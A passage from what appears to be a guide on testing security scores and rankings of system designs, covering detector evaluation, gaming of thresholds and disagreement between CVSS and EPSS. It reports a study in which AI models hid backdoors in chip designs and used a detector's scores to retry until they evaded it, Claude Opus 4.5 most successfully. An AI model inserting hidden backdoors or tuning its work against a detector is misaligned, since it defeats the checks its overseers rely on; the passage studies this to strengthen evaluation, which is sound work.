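In *TrojanGYM*, Sreekumar, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test on a detector for backdoored chips. Four AI models each tried to hide four kinds of backdoors in four chip designs, 64 cases in total. Each design also had to pass functional tests. If the detector flagged a design, the model saw the detector's scores and could try again, up to four attempts in total.

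| | Undetected on the first attempt | Undetected by the fourth attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the four models | 12.5% | 36% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 12.5% | 68.75% |

A reviewer who looked only at first attempts would have greatly overestimated the detector's effectiveness. The final figures also overstate it, because they count designs that did not work as failures to evade detection. Claude Opus 4.5 produced working designs in 12 of its 16 cases, and 11 of those 12 escaped detection.

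The detector had caught only half of an earlier set of 14 AI-written backdoors, so a stronger one might have lasted longer. But the most capable of the four models gained far more from the feedback than the others, and newer models would probably do even better.

This test involved a pass-fail decision, but the organizer can test a ranking the same way, by recalculating tau on the paid designers' designs. If tau falls from 0.6 for ordinary designs to 0 for these, the score is useful only for finding accidental flaws. If tau stays at 0.6, these designers failed to defeat the score with this budget. A more capable AI might still do so, for the reasons given in the discussion of gaming.

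### Signs of a failing ranking

A ranking that passed these tests can still fail on a new set of designs. Three signs are easy to check.

| Sign | Possible cause | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Small changes in the weights reverse the order | The designs are close, or each is better on different measures | Treat them as unranked and examine the differences |
| Scores cluster just under the threshold | Designers are adjusting their designs until they pass | Score them with a measure the designers have not seen |
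| Independent measures disagree | The measures capture different things, or one is failing | Inspect the designs on which they differ most |

The reviewer should decide in advance what counts as a small change. In the example, A overtakes B once administrator rights count for more than about 52 percent, with the rest divided equally. A reviewer who had chosen 50 percent should not claim to know that B is safer.

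Clustering is likely whenever designers can see their scores and resubmit. In the *TrojanGYM* test, the models stopped as soon as a design fell below the detector's threshold, so they had no reason to lower its score further. Honest designers also stop improving a design once it meets a limit, so clustering does not prove bad intent. The reviewer can compare the last version that failed with the first that passed. If the change removed an entry point or a right, the design has probably improved. If it only rearranged the code, the reviewer should disregard the better score.

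Even established scores often disagree. *Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals* (2025) applied four scoring systems, including CVSS and EPSS, to 600 vulnerabilities in Microsoft products. When the researchers sorted the scores into categories, the systems agreed barely more often than chance would predict, partly because EPSS gives much lower numbers than the others. Rank correlations, which ignore differences in scale, were still mostly weak.

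Agreement between measures is reassuring only if they are independent. *When Cyber Scoring Systems Diverge* (2026) found rank correlations of 0.82 and 0.86 between corresponding parts of two versions of CVSS, but only moderate ones between CVSS and EPSS. Two versions of the same score tend to share the same weaknesses. CVSS and EPSS can disagree without either being wrong, because CVSS rates severity and EPSS predicts attacks.

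If these checks do not settle the matter, the reviewer can reject every candidate. The best design in a ranking may still be too dangerous to use. If the data that A and B protect is worth $1 million to a thief, a $60,000 attack is well worth its cost, and B's advantage over A hardly matters. The reviewer should therefore set a minimum standard before comparing designs and include the present system as a candidate. If only the present system meets the standard, keeping it is the better choice. If no candidate does, the reviewer can ask for new designs with fewer rights and tighter external limits.
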